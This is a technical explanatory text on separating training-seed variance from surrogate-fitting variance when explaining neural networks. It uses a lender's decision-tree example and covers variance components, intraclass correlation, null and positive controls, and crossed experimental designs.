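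Later studies found larger differences between seeds outside the training distribution. Ginjala and colleagues trained their speech model with six seeds on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different speech collection, the rates differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest error rate.

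They also compared the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how strongly the model compresses its audio. The seed caused more variation than compression for 23 of 30 combinations of speaker grouping and fairness measure. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, that number fell to 6. But adding data doesn't reliably reduce variation between seeds, which had increased when they went from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech.

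Networks trained with different seeds can have similar validation losses but differ widely in accuracy, even on their own test set. *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about musical performances. Three seeds gave validation losses between 0.198 and 0.207, but test accuracies of 91.6%, 97.3% and 99.1%. Most of the spread came from comparison questions, on which accuracy was about 76% with one seed and 100% with another.

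How much networks differ across seeds also depends on the metric. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input will leave the network's answer unchanged. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between the best and worst seeds was 83%. For ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the paper cites an earlier study of 50 seeds that found a standard deviation of 0.1% and a gap of 0.5%.

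A disagreement rate can miss differences too. If one network gives an applicant a 51% chance of default and the other gives 95%, both may refuse the loan, and the disagreement rate counts them as identical. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the full output probabilities instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)},$$

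which is zero only when the two distributions $p$ and $p'$ match. If the lender fits its trees to scores rather than to decisions, it should compare scores as well.

### Is the spread only noise from the test set?

Jordan argues that much of the variation in test accuracy has little to do with the quality of the networks. Across 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best network scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so picking the best seed would have been almost useless.

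A formula explains why. Let the true error be a network's error rate over the whole distribution from which the test examples come. For a test set of $n$ examples, the expected variance between seeds is

$$\text{Var}(\text{test error}) = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\text{Var}(\text{true error}) + \frac{1}{n}\,E\big[\text{Var}(\text{error on one example})\big].$$

The second term is positive even if all the networks are equally good, because they make mistakes on different examples. Jordan subtracted it and estimated that the true error had a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. For a calibrated yes-or-no classifier, the second term is about $e/2n$. With 5% error and the lender's 1,000 applicants, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and two equally good networks typically differ by about 0.7 points. Scores of 95.5% and 95% are therefore not a good reason to prefer one network over the other.

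But equally accurate networks can still be different functions. The second term is nonzero only because retrained networks treat individual examples differently. Jordan's networks disagreed on about 5% of test images, although their true accuracy hardly varied. The argument therefore justifies ignoring small gaps in accuracy, but it doesn't justify the lender dismissing a changed tree as noise.

Jordan also found exceptions. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of the true error was 0.034 points on ordinary pictures but 0.257 on sketches. For fine-tuned BERT, it was 2.08 points with the large version, ten times the figure for the smaller version. The image results agree with D'Amour and colleagues, who found that the spread in accuracy among their 50 image networks was consistent with chance on ImageNet but not on ObjectNet.

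Other evidence supports the exceptions. Noise from the test set should shrink as the set grows, so Ginjala and colleagues expanded their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. They measured the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served groups. The uncertainty from the choice of recordings became nine times smaller, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. The study of certified robustness checked whether seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, and found correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%, compared with 3.1% in Jordan's work.

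### Adding the seed to claims of superiority

When researchers report that model A beats model B, they often test only whether the result could be an accident of the test set. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the seed to this calculation for medical imaging. Suppose A leads B by an average of $d$ on $n$ test images, where the score measures how well a model outlines an organ or tumour. The probability that B is really at least as good is

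$$P = T_{n-1}\!\left(-\frac{d}{SE}\right), \qquad SE^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r s_A s_B}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

Here $T_{n-1}$ is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores across images, and $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. The new terms, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, are the standard deviations across seeds.

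Sanchez and colleagues use $s = 0.197$, $r = 0.67$ and $\delta = 0.01$, or one percentage point. With 100 test images, A needs a lead of about 2.7 points to bring $P$ below 5% if we ignore the seed, and about 3.5 points if we include it. A larger test set shrinks only the first part of $SE^2$, so even with unlimited images A would need a lead of about 2.3 points, and a one-point lead would be false about 24% of the time.

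These thresholds may be too strict. The estimate of $\delta$ comes from studies with 16 to 188 test cases. By Jordan's formula, the spread between seeds on such small sets already includes some noise from the test set, so the calculation counts part of that noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the problem for large test sets.

The lender needs to include $\delta$ if it claims that a new training method is better, but not if it only wants to know which of two finished networks makes fewer mistakes, because their seeds are already fixed. For a claim about training methods, several networks per method are preferable, since averaging over $k$ seeds divides $\delta^2$ by $k$. The Multi-Bootstrap, a resampling method, can account for seeds and test cases together.

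*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses reruns with a new seed as the control for every comparison between training methods. In its experiments, the variation between runs was about twice the usual sampling error, and some of the differences the project had reported were too small to distinguish from a rerun. Ginjala and colleagues recommend interpreting a difference between two systems with one run each only if it exceeds 2.77 times the standard deviation across seeds.

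The lender needs this control for its trees as well. Suppose it retrains on this year's loans and debt replaces income at the root. Before concluding that borrowers have changed, it should retrain on last year's loans with a few new seeds and see how often debt is at the root of those trees too.

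## How can the total variance be divided between network and surrogate?

If the lender retrains on last year's loans with several new seeds and fits one tree to each network, it learns how much its trees vary when the loans stay the same. It can't tell how much of that variation comes from the networks and how much from fitting the trees, because each tree has both a new network seed and a new fitting seed. To separate the two, it needs to fit several trees to each network with different fitting seeds.

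### The law of total variance

Let $Y$ be a numerical property of the tree. In the lender's case, $Y$ is the share of the tree's total impurity reduction that comes from splits on income. Each split lowers the average Gini index of the applicants it divides, and the total is the sum of these reductions, each weighted by the number of applicants divided. If the splits on income contribute 38% of the total, $Y = 0.38$.

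For a network with seed $s$, let $E[Y \mid s]$ be the average of $Y$ over all possible refits, and $\text{Var}(Y \mid s)$ its variance over those refits. Then

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_s\big(E[Y \mid s]\big) + E_s\big(\text{Var}(Y \mid s)\big).$$

The variance of the averages, $\text{Var}_s(E[Y \mid s])$, is the network variance, $\sigma_N^2$. The average of the variances, $E_s(\text{Var}(Y \mid s))$, is the surrogate-fitting variance averaged over networks, $\sigma_F^2$.

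The proof splits each tree's deviation from the overall mean $\mu$ into two parts, $Y - \mu = (Y - \mu_s) + (\mu_s - \mu)$, where $\mu_s = E[Y \mid s]$. Squaring and averaging gives the two variances plus a cross term, the average of $2(Y - \mu_s)(\mu_s - \mu)$. For any one network, $\mu_s - \mu$ is constant and $Y - \mu_s$ averages to zero, so the cross term is zero.

The earlier example with 100 trees per network shows why one tree per network is not enough. Let $Y$ be 1 if the tree's root tests income and 0 otherwise, and suppose training produces one of two networks with equal probability.

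| Trees with income at the root (network 1, network 2) | Total variance | Network variance | Fitting variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 52% | 0.2488 | 0.0002 | 0.2486 |
| 98%, 3% | 0.2500 | 0.2256 | 0.0244 |

In both cases, a lender that fits one tree to each newly trained network sees income at the root about half the time. The total variance is almost the same, but nearly all of it comes from fitting in one case and from the networks in the other. Fitting one tree to each of a thousand networks would measure the total very precisely but would not divide it between these two sources. Fitting a thousand trees to a single network would not divide it either, because it would measure only that network's fitting variance.

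The lender should also save each trained network and fit all of that network's trees to the saved copy. Summers and Dinneen found that retraining with the same seed can produce a different network unless the hardware calculations are repeatable. If the lender retrained before every refit, its estimate of the fitting variance would include some of the variation between networks.

### Estimates from several trees per network

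Suppose the lender trains $k$ networks and fits $m$ trees to each, using a new fitting seed every time. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the value for tree $j$ of network $i$, $\bar Y_i$ the mean for network $i$, and $\bar Y$ the overall mean. The within-network mean square estimates the fitting variance:

$$\hat\sigma_F^2 = \frac{1}{k(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i)^2.$$

With one tree per network, $m - 1$ is zero and the estimate doesn't exist.

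The obvious estimate of the network variance is the variance of the network means,

$$V = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\bar Y_i - \bar Y)^2.$$

But this is too large on average. Each mean comes from only $m$ trees, so the means would differ somewhat even if all the networks were identical. The expected value of $V$ is $\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_F^2/m$, and the estimate therefore subtracts the part due to fitting:

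$$\hat\sigma_N^2 = V - \frac{\hat\sigma_F^2}{m}.$$

Statisticians call this set-up a one-way random effects model. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) describes it for clinical studies that measure each patient several times. Here the networks correspond to the patients and the refits to the repeated measurements.

Now suppose the lender trains five networks and fits four trees to each. The networks' mean income shares are 0.30, 0.34, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.46, and the within-network variance is 0.006. The variance of the five means is 0.004. We would expect fitting to contribute $0.006/4 = 0.0015$ of this, more than a third, which leaves an estimated network variance of 0.0025.

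The intraclass correlation expresses the result as a share of the total:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_F^2}.$$

For the lender, differences between networks account for $0.0025/0.0085 = 0.29$, or about 29%, of the variance between single trees. This fraction is also the correlation between the income shares of two trees for the same network, so if one is unusually high, the other tends to be high too, but only weakly. The typical (root-mean-square) difference in income share is 0.11 between two trees for the same network and 0.13 between trees for different networks. A lender that compares one old tree with one new tree could hardly tell whether they came from the same network.

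The estimated ICC tends to be slightly too low when there are few groups, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Atenafu, Hamid and colleagues (2012) measured this bias in simulations in *Bias-corrected estimator for intraclass correlation coefficient*. In their smallest datasets, the average estimate of a true ICC of 0.5 was 0.47 when the data were normally distributed and 0.44 when the differences between groups were skewed. This bias is small compared with the uncertainty from having only five networks.

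### Do the networks differ at all?

The usual test compares the variance of the means with what fitting alone would produce:

$$F = \frac{mV}{\hat\sigma_F^2}.$$

If the network variance is zero, $F$ should be close to 1. The lender gets $4 \times 0.004 / 0.006 = 2.67$. With five networks and 20 trees, $F$ has 4 and 15 degrees of freedom. If the networks don't differ and the data are roughly normal, $F$ exceeds 3.06 only 5% of the time. The lender's result is below this threshold, and a value of 2.67 or more would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

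That is weak evidence that the networks are the same, because if the true variances equaled the lender's estimates, an experiment of this size would pass the 5% threshold only about 37% of the time.

More refits make the test much stronger. With 20 trees per network and the same variances, the expected value of $mV$ is $20 \times 0.0025 + 0.006 = 0.056$, or 9.3 times the fitting variance. The threshold for this ratio would be about 2.5, so the lender would probably conclude that its networks differ.

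Five networks give only a rough estimate of how much the networks differ. For normal data, $(k-1)mV$ divided by $m\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_F^2$ has a chi-square distribution with $k - 1$ degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom, the middle 95% of this distribution is between 0.48 and 11.14. If $mV$ is 0.056, then $20\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_F^2$ is between about 0.020 and 0.46. Subtracting $\sigma_F^2 = 0.006$ and dividing by 20 gives a network variance between about 0.0007 and 0.023, so the standard deviation of the income share across networks could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.15.

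Even with unlimited refits, the range would only narrow to about 0.0009 to 0.021. The lender would then know each network's average income share exactly, but it would still have only five networks and would have to train more to get a better estimate.

### Negative estimates

The estimated network variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't. If the five means had been closer together, with a variance of 0.001, the estimate would be $0.001 - 0.0015 = -0.0005$. This happens whenever $F$ is below 1. Liljequist and colleagues regard such a result as an unlucky estimate, which is more likely when there are few groups. With the lender's five networks and four refits of each, the estimate would be negative about 18% of the time if the true network variance were 0.0025, and about 56% of the time if it were zero.

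Many analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. This is reasonable for describing a single experiment, but it raises the average across experiments because the estimates that are too high stay as they are. *A comparison of seven random‐effects models for meta‐analyses* found this upward bias in estimates of the variance between medical studies. If the lender averages the network variance over many properties of the tree, it should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would make the average positive even when there is no network variance.

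A negative estimate can also mean that the model is wrong. *On Jones et al.’s method for extending Bland-Altman plots*, which deals with several observers who measure the same patients, lists both this and chance as possible causes. This could happen if the lender reused the same four pseudo-samples for every network. Suppose one of them makes income look important in all five networks. This raises the variance within each network but shifts all five means equally, so it doesn't affect the variance between them. Subtracting the full $\hat\sigma_F^2/m$ then removes too much. If half of the fitting variance of 0.006 came from such common shifts, the estimated network variance would average 0.00175 instead of 0.0025. Reusing pseudo-samples has advantages, but it requires different formulas.

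### Comparing whole trees

The income share reduces each tree to a single number. To compare whole trees, the lender can choose a measure of the distance between two trees, such as the share of test applicants to whom they give different answers. It then calculates $W$, the average distance between trees for the same network, and $B$, the average distance between trees for different networks. Five networks with four trees each give 190 pairs of trees, 30 for the same network and 160 for different networks.

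For a single number such as the income share, this is equivalent to the variance calculation if the distance is the squared difference. Two trees for the same network have an expected squared difference of $2\sigma_F^2$, and two trees for different networks have $2\sigma_F^2 + 2\sigma_N^2$. Therefore

$$\sigma_N^2 = \frac{B - W}{2}, \qquad \text{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B}.$$

In the lender's experiment, $W$ is 0.012 and $B$ is 0.017, which again gives a network variance of 0.0025 and an intraclass correlation of 0.29.

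Suppose the lender now compares the trees' answers instead, and finds that two trees for the same network disagree on 7% of applicants on average, while two trees for different networks disagree on 10%. Retraining adds 3 percentage points to the 7% disagreement found with the network fixed. The lender can compare structure the same way by setting the distance between two trees to 0 if they have the same structure and 1 if they do not.

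For both of these distances, the true average between networks can't be smaller than the true average within them, because each distance is proportional to a squared distance between lists of numbers. Other measures, such as the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another, lack this guarantee. For those measures, a difference between $B$ and $W$ may still be informative, but we can't interpret it as a variance.

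The 190 distances are not independent, since each tree appears in 19 of them, so a test that assumes independence would greatly overstate the certainty of the result. Instead, the lender can shuffle the 20 trees among the five networks at random, recalculate $B - W$, and repeat this many times. If very few of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, the networks probably affect the trees.

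### Different patterns with the same variance

The same fitting variance can come from very different distributions of trees. A fitting variance of about 0.006 could mean that the income shares for one network form a bell curve around 0.38, or that half of the trees have a share of 0.30 and the other half 0.46, perhaps because two root splits are nearly tied. In the second case, no tree has a share close to the average of 0.38, and the lender would do better to report the two versions separately.

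The average over networks can also hide large differences in stability. If refitting did not change the tree for four of the five networks but gave a variance of 0.03 for the fifth, the average would again be 0.006. The lender would conclude that its trees are moderately unstable, when four of its networks have perfectly stable trees.

Clusters of networks matter even more, because very different clusters can produce almost the same variance. The network variance would be 0.0025 if half of the seeds gave networks with an average income share of 0.33 and half gave 0.43. It would be almost the same if 99 seeds in 100 gave 0.38 and the remaining one gave 0.88. In the second case, a lender with five networks has about a 95% chance of having none that rely so heavily on income. The chi-square interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the differences between networks are roughly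 normal. A plot with one column of points per network would reveal clusters among the trees the lender has, but not a kind of network that the lender hasn't sampled.

### Model and learner uncertainty

Researchers in interpretable machine learning make the same division for other kinds of explanation, such as the commonly used partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To calculate a point on the plot, the analyst sets income to, say, 40,000 for every applicant in a sample, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the predictions. A different sample of applicants gives a slightly different curve, even for the same model.

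*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) illustrates the two sources of variation with simulated data in which one input has no effect on the outcome. It compares ten curves for one random forest, each calculated from a different sample of 100 cases, with ten curves from newly trained forests. A single curve can show an apparent effect where none exists, and recalculating it for the same forest captures only part of the uncertainty.

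Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023) named the two cases the model-PD and the learner-PD in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*. The model-PD is the partial dependence of one fixed model, and its only uncertainty comes from the sample used to calculate it. The learner-PD is the average partial dependence over the models that a training procedure produces, so its uncertainty also includes the differences between models. The lender needs the model-PD to study the network it has deployed, and the learner-PD to study what its training procedure tends to produce.

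They then tested how often 95% confidence intervals for the learner-PD contained the true value. When each of 15 models had fresh data, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time, as intended. When the 15 models were trained on resamples of a single dataset, intervals from the ordinary formula contained it only 33% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and the data, because the models shared much of their training data and were therefore more alike than independent ones. Correcting for the overlap raised these figures to between 80% and 98%.

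Leaving out the variation from calculating the explanation can be just as damaging. In another simulation, Molnar and colleagues trained a linear model on part of a dataset of 200 cases. Intervals that accounted for uncertainty about the model but ignored the sampling error in the partial dependence contained the true value 34% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that included both sources.

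Learner uncertainty includes variation from the training data as well as from any random steps of the algorithm. The lender's network variance is narrower because the lender changed only the seed. The value of 0.0025 therefore applies to networks trained on last year's loans, and would probably be larger if each network were trained on its own sample of borrowers.

How the variance divides also depends on the explanation method. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared partial dependence with accumulated local effects, a method that adds up small changes in the prediction across narrow intervals of an input. They trained 30 models on separate simulated datasets, then held each model fixed and recalculated its explanation on 30 new datasets. For one input to a deliberately overfitted ensemble of trees, calculating the explanation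 contributed about 3% of the variance for partial dependence and about 58% for accumulated local effects, when the explanation used as many cases as the model's training set. The training procedure was the same for both, so a large share of fitting variance for one kind of explanation doesn't imply a large share for another.

Heiß and colleagues also got negative estimates. They calculated the model variance by subtracting the estimation variance from the total, and for accumulated local effects the estimation variance was sometimes larger than the total. They suspected that unstable assignment of cases to intervals was the cause, and they left out the model variance where the estimate was negative.

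Filling in missing data can add a third source of variance, which Golchian and Wright (2025) studied in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*. They deleted values from simulated datasets, filled the gaps either once or many times with different plausible values, and then trained and explained models on the completed data. Filling the gaps once made the estimated variance too small, while filling them repeatedly brought the coverage of the confidence intervals close to the intended level in most cases. If the lender fills in missing incomes once and trains all five networks on the result, the networks share any error in those guesses. Neither of the lender's variances can include that error, because an experiment can only measure variation from the steps it repeats.

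### Training and unlearning seeds

Machine unlearning has almost the same structure as fitting a surrogate. It aims to remove the influence of certain training examples from a trained network without retraining it from scratch. Many unlearning methods make random choices, so researchers often run a method several times on one trained network and report the spread. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, argue that this leaves out the more important source of variation, the seed used to train the network.

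With $I$ trained networks and $J$ unlearning runs for each, the average result has variance

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{J}\right).$$

Increasing $J$ reduces only the part of the variance due to unlearning. Similarly, if the lender wants to know the average income share for its training procedure, fitting more trees to each network reduces only the part due to tree fitting. An estimate from one hundred trees for one network would have a standard deviation of about 0.051, compared with 0.041 for one tree for each of five networks.

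Lanyon and colleagues trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset and applied each unlearning method ten times to every classifier. In one set of experiments, the classifiers sorted pictures into 20 broad categories, and the methods had to remove one narrower class within a category. The table gives the variance of accuracy on the removed class, in squared percentage points, averaged over five choices of that class. The last column averages the five separate coefficients, so it can differ from the ratio of the averages.

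| Unlearning method | Variance from training | Variance from unlearning | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, corrected version | 295.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| UNSIR | 32.2 | 27.7 | 0.48 |
| Bad Teacher | 7.6 | 12.0 | 0.39 |
| Random Labels | 7.2 | 43.4 | 0.18 |

When the methods had to remove a whole category instead, training contributed more to the variance than unlearning did for most of them. Random Labels, which gives the unwanted images random wrong labels and trains a little further, was an exception, with most of its variance coming from the unlearning. One unlearning run per network would have been enough to measure that method's total variance, but not to show how much came from each source.

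SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the data to be removed. It has no random steps, so ten runs on one network give identical results. This looks like perfect reliability, but the results across networks had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. A surrogate tree could give the same false impression of reliability if an algorithm without random steps fits it to a fixed set of inputs, as in the work of Schaaf and colleagues.

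The original SSD code gave different results from run to run only because it mistakenly averaged over batches of images before squaring, so the result depended on how the images were shuffled into batches. Lanyon and colleagues corrected this, and the variance from unlearning fell to zero. A lender that finds a large fitting variance should check its code for accidental dependence on the order of the data.

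Lanyon and colleagues also tested unlearning on a small language model, with five training seeds and one unlearning run per seed. Some methods' results varied widely, which they attribute to the training seed. But with one run per trained model, the spread reflects the total variance, and for methods with random steps, some of it may come from the unlearning itself.

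## Which experiment tells the two sources apart?

Before the lender fits more trees, it should write down the claim it wants to test. "Trees for network 1 usually split on income first" is about one finished network. The lender can test it by fitting more trees to network 1, and training more networks wouldn't help. "Our recipe produces networks whose trees usually split on income first" is about a training recipe, meaning the data, architecture and settings but not the seed. To test that, the lender needs several networks and several trees for each.

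| Claim | Networks | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1's trees split on income first | Network 1 only | Many |
| Networks 1 and 2 give different trees | Those two only | Many for each |
| The recipe gives trees that split on income first | Several | Several for each |
| A new recipe changes the trees | Several from each recipe | Several for each |

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make the same distinction between a single trained model and the procedure that produced it. They released 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds, because most published findings about BERT came from a few released models. In one test, they measured how closely a system's interpretation of pronouns followed the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across BERT seeds, so a researcher with a single version could have found a strong bias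 or hardly any.

Error bars can also leave out variation across training seeds. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with hidden information, points out that a bootstrap interval for one trained model does not include this variation.

### Two copies of one network

A null control is an experiment in which the true difference is zero. The lender makes two copies of network 1's saved weights, calls them A and B, and runs the whole analysis on them as if B were a retrained network.

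The experiment should start by using the same fitting seed for both copies. If the two trees don't match exactly, the seed is not controlling every random step. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) applies this check to training. It runs the same stretch of training twice from each of three saved checkpoints and requires the weights, optimiser state and raw outputs to agree bit for bit. It also checks that no restored copy shares memory with the saved network, since training the copy could otherwise silently alter the original.

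The lender then gives each copy its own fitting seeds, so any difference between the trees for A and B now comes from fitting. Fitting trees takes little compute, so the lender can repeat the comparison 200 times. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should falsely report a difference in about 10 of the 200 comparisons. If it reports a difference in 40 of them, the analysis has a fault, and the lender should look for it before training anything.

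Small experiments particularly need this control, because their estimates can be well above zero when the true value is zero. *PhysWeep* (2026), which tests whether video generators obey the physical settings in a request, simulated experiments the size of its own in which the true share of variance was zero. The uncorrected estimate averaged about 0.18, and the corrected one about 0.07. The lender should therefore compare its estimate with the null control's as well as with zero.

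The null control for a claim about a recipe is a rerun of the old recipe with a new seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends running this control before comparing recipes. Three of its models, fine-tuned to reason in Greek and identical except for the seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the project measured.

### A planted change

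A method that never finds a difference passes the null control because it has no false alarms. The lender therefore also needs a positive control, a change of known size that the method must detect. The lender can create one without any training by adding a rule to network 1 that refuses every applicant whose debt is above some threshold. By setting the threshold so that the rule changes 1%, 3% or 10% of the decisions, the lender can find the smallest change that its experiment reliably detects. Nair and colleagues tested their method on planted rule changes.

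A negative result is hard to interpret without a positive control. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for directions in which a language model's loss was unusually flat. Near an ordinary minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, an exponent of 2, and flatter directions have higher exponents. All the measured exponents were close to 2. Nadaf also tested the fitting method on a planted curve with an exponent of 4, and it returned 4.00, so the method does not always return 2.

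A change based on a debt threshold is easy for a tree to detect, because the tree can represent it with one split. Retraining is more likely to change scattered decisions about borderline applicants. The lender should plant a change of that kind too, for example by adding a small smooth function of several inputs to the network's score.

### Shared pseudo-inputs

When the lender compares networks 1 and 2, it can generate a separate set of applicants for each or give both the same set. Each network still labels a shared set itself, so the two pseudo-samples have the same inputs but may have different labels. Suppose the lender uses three shared sets and records each tree's income share.

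| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Network 2 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Difference | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The income share varies a lot between sets, but set 2 makes income look important for both networks and set 1 makes it look less important for both, so the difference between the networks varies much less. Pairing the trees by set gives a standard error of about 0.012 for the mean difference, compared with about 0.046 if the six trees came from six unrelated sets.

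*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives the general formula, for an economic simulation that runs two policies with the same random seeds. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the results for one seed, the average difference over $n$ shared seeds has variance

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\text{Var}(Y_1) + \text{Var}(Y_2) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2)\big].$$

With separate seeds, the covariance is zero. Sharing seeds improves the comparison if the two results tend to rise and fall together, and worsens it if they move in opposite directions.

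Sharing inputs is harder when the algorithm draws new ones as it builds the tree, as with the approximation trees of Zhou and colleagues. Once two trees split differently at the root, the algorithm samples from different regions for each, and the same seed no longer produces the same applicants. The lender can avoid this by generating one large pool of applicants in advance and drawing the inputs for both trees from it.

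### The crossed model

A crossed design extends the sharing to every network and every fitting seed. With five networks and four fitting seeds, the lender fits 20 trees, one for each pair. The model for tree $j$ of network $i$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + N_i + F_j + (NF)_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $N_i$ is the effect of network $i$, and $F_j$ is the effect that fitting seed $j$ has on every network's tree. The interaction $(NF)_{ij}$ is the effect specific to the combination of network $i$ and seed $j$. For example, a set of applicants might favour income for most networks but debt for network 2, because network 2 labels a few of them differently.

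Subtracting the results for two networks with the same fitting seed gives

$$Y_{1j} - Y_{2j} = (N_1 - N_2) + (NF)_{1j} - (NF)_{2j}.$$

The common effect $F_j$ has cancelled, but the interaction remains. Averaging over more fitting seeds is the only way to shrink it.

The fitting variance $\sigma_F^2$ therefore has two parts, the variance $\sigma_C^2$ of the common effects and the variance $\sigma_{NF}^2$ of the interactions. In the earlier example the fitting variance was 0.006, and half of that came from common effects, so each part is 0.003. The network variance was 0.0025. The table gives the standard errors for four trees per network.

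| What the lender estimates | Separate pseudo-inputs | Shared pseudo-inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two given networks | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| Recipe's mean, from five networks | 0.028 | 0.037 |

Sharing applicant sets makes the comparison between networks more precise. It also makes the mean less precise, because an unusual set now shifts all five networks together, and training more networks doesn't average that shift away. To estimate the network variance from a crossed design, the lender subtracts $\sigma_{NF}^2/m$, not $\sigma_F^2/m$, from the variance of the network means.

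*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), which studies agents that write to their own memory, measured both effects of sharing. It ran five language models on every seed, for 45 runs in all, and results from the same seed had a correlation of 0.69. For the average over all models, the 45 runs carried as much information as 12 independent ones, and the standard error was 0.105, compared with 0.056 if the runs were assumed independent. For comparisons within a seed, the seed's effect cancelled, and the correct standard error was 0.034, slightly smaller than the 0.037 calculated by assuming independence.

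*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) writes the standard crossed model with an ordinary error term in place of the interaction. With only one tree per pair, the lender can't separate the interaction from the error. This doesn't matter if the fitting seed controls all the randomness, because a second run on the same pair would return the same tree. If the network gives random outputs, the lender has to fit more than one tree per pair.

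*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) used a full version of this design. Two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, learned to find a red ball in a small grid world. Each kind had 30 training seeds, and every trained agent played the same 64 test maps, which correspond to the lender's sets of applicants, three more times with new random draws. For the agent without memory, the variance was 0.091 between maps and 0.003 between training seeds, but both kinds of agent played the same maps, so a hard map lowered both scores. Estimating the gap between the two kinds of agent to within 5 percentage points would take 21 seeds on those 64 maps, but 178 for a claim about new maps, because the gap varies from map to map.

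### Frozen noise and confounded seeds

Fixing one fitting seed for all networks makes every tree reproducible but leaves the fitting noise in it. With only fitting seed 1, the results for different networks are

$$Y_{i1} = \mu + N_i + F_1 + (NF)_{i1},$$

and their variance is $\sigma_N^2 + \sigma_{NF}^2$. In the lender's example that is 0.0055, more than twice the true network variance.

Reveron-Fonseca's agents show how misleading repeatable test results can be. During training, each agent's test used random draws fixed by the map, so retesting the same weights would always give the same result. One measure, a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had "acquired" the task, depended on two consecutive test scores passing a threshold. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved agents with new random draws, the verdict changed for 8 of the 30 agents with memory. Evaluation noise made up an estimated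 76% of the variance in these verdicts.

The opposite mistake is to let one seed change too much. Many programs use a single global seed for everything, including splitting the data into training and test sets. Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, trained a small network to predict the next state in planning problems, such as how a stack of blocks looks after a robot moves one. They used seeds 42, 123 and 456, and each seed also determined which fifth of the shuffled problems was held out for testing.

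There were only five to ten problems per domain, and seeds 42 and 456 happened to hold out the same ones. The 1.5-point difference between those two runs therefore came from training alone. Seed 123 held out different problems, and its result differed by 11.0 points. Most of the spread came from the choice of test problems, though the three scores alone could have suggested that training was very unstable. The spread understates the effect of that choice, because the three seeds gave only two different splits.

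Shlomi and colleagues could confirm the coincidence because they had also scored reference methods that involve no training, and these gave exactly the same results with seeds 42 and 456. The lender can run the same check by scoring a fixed rule, such as "approve everyone with an income above 40,000", under each seed. If the score changes, the seed is changing the data.

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* had a similar problem because its seed also selected each run's topic, and the paper warns that the seed "is not a noise knob". The lender should use four separate seeds, one each for the data split, the network's training, the pseudo-inputs and the fitting algorithm.

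Confounding can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose the lender trains networks with increasing amounts of dropout and uses a different fitting seed for each amount. If the seeds used at higher dropout happen to give income more weight, dropout will seem to make income more important. *PhysWeep* simulated an extreme case, a generator whose output depended only on the seed, not on the requested setting. When the seeds varied systematically with the setting, the estimated response was 1.006, where 1 means the output follows the setting exactly. Pairing every setting with every seed prevents this, because each setting then gets the same seeds.

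### The permutation test

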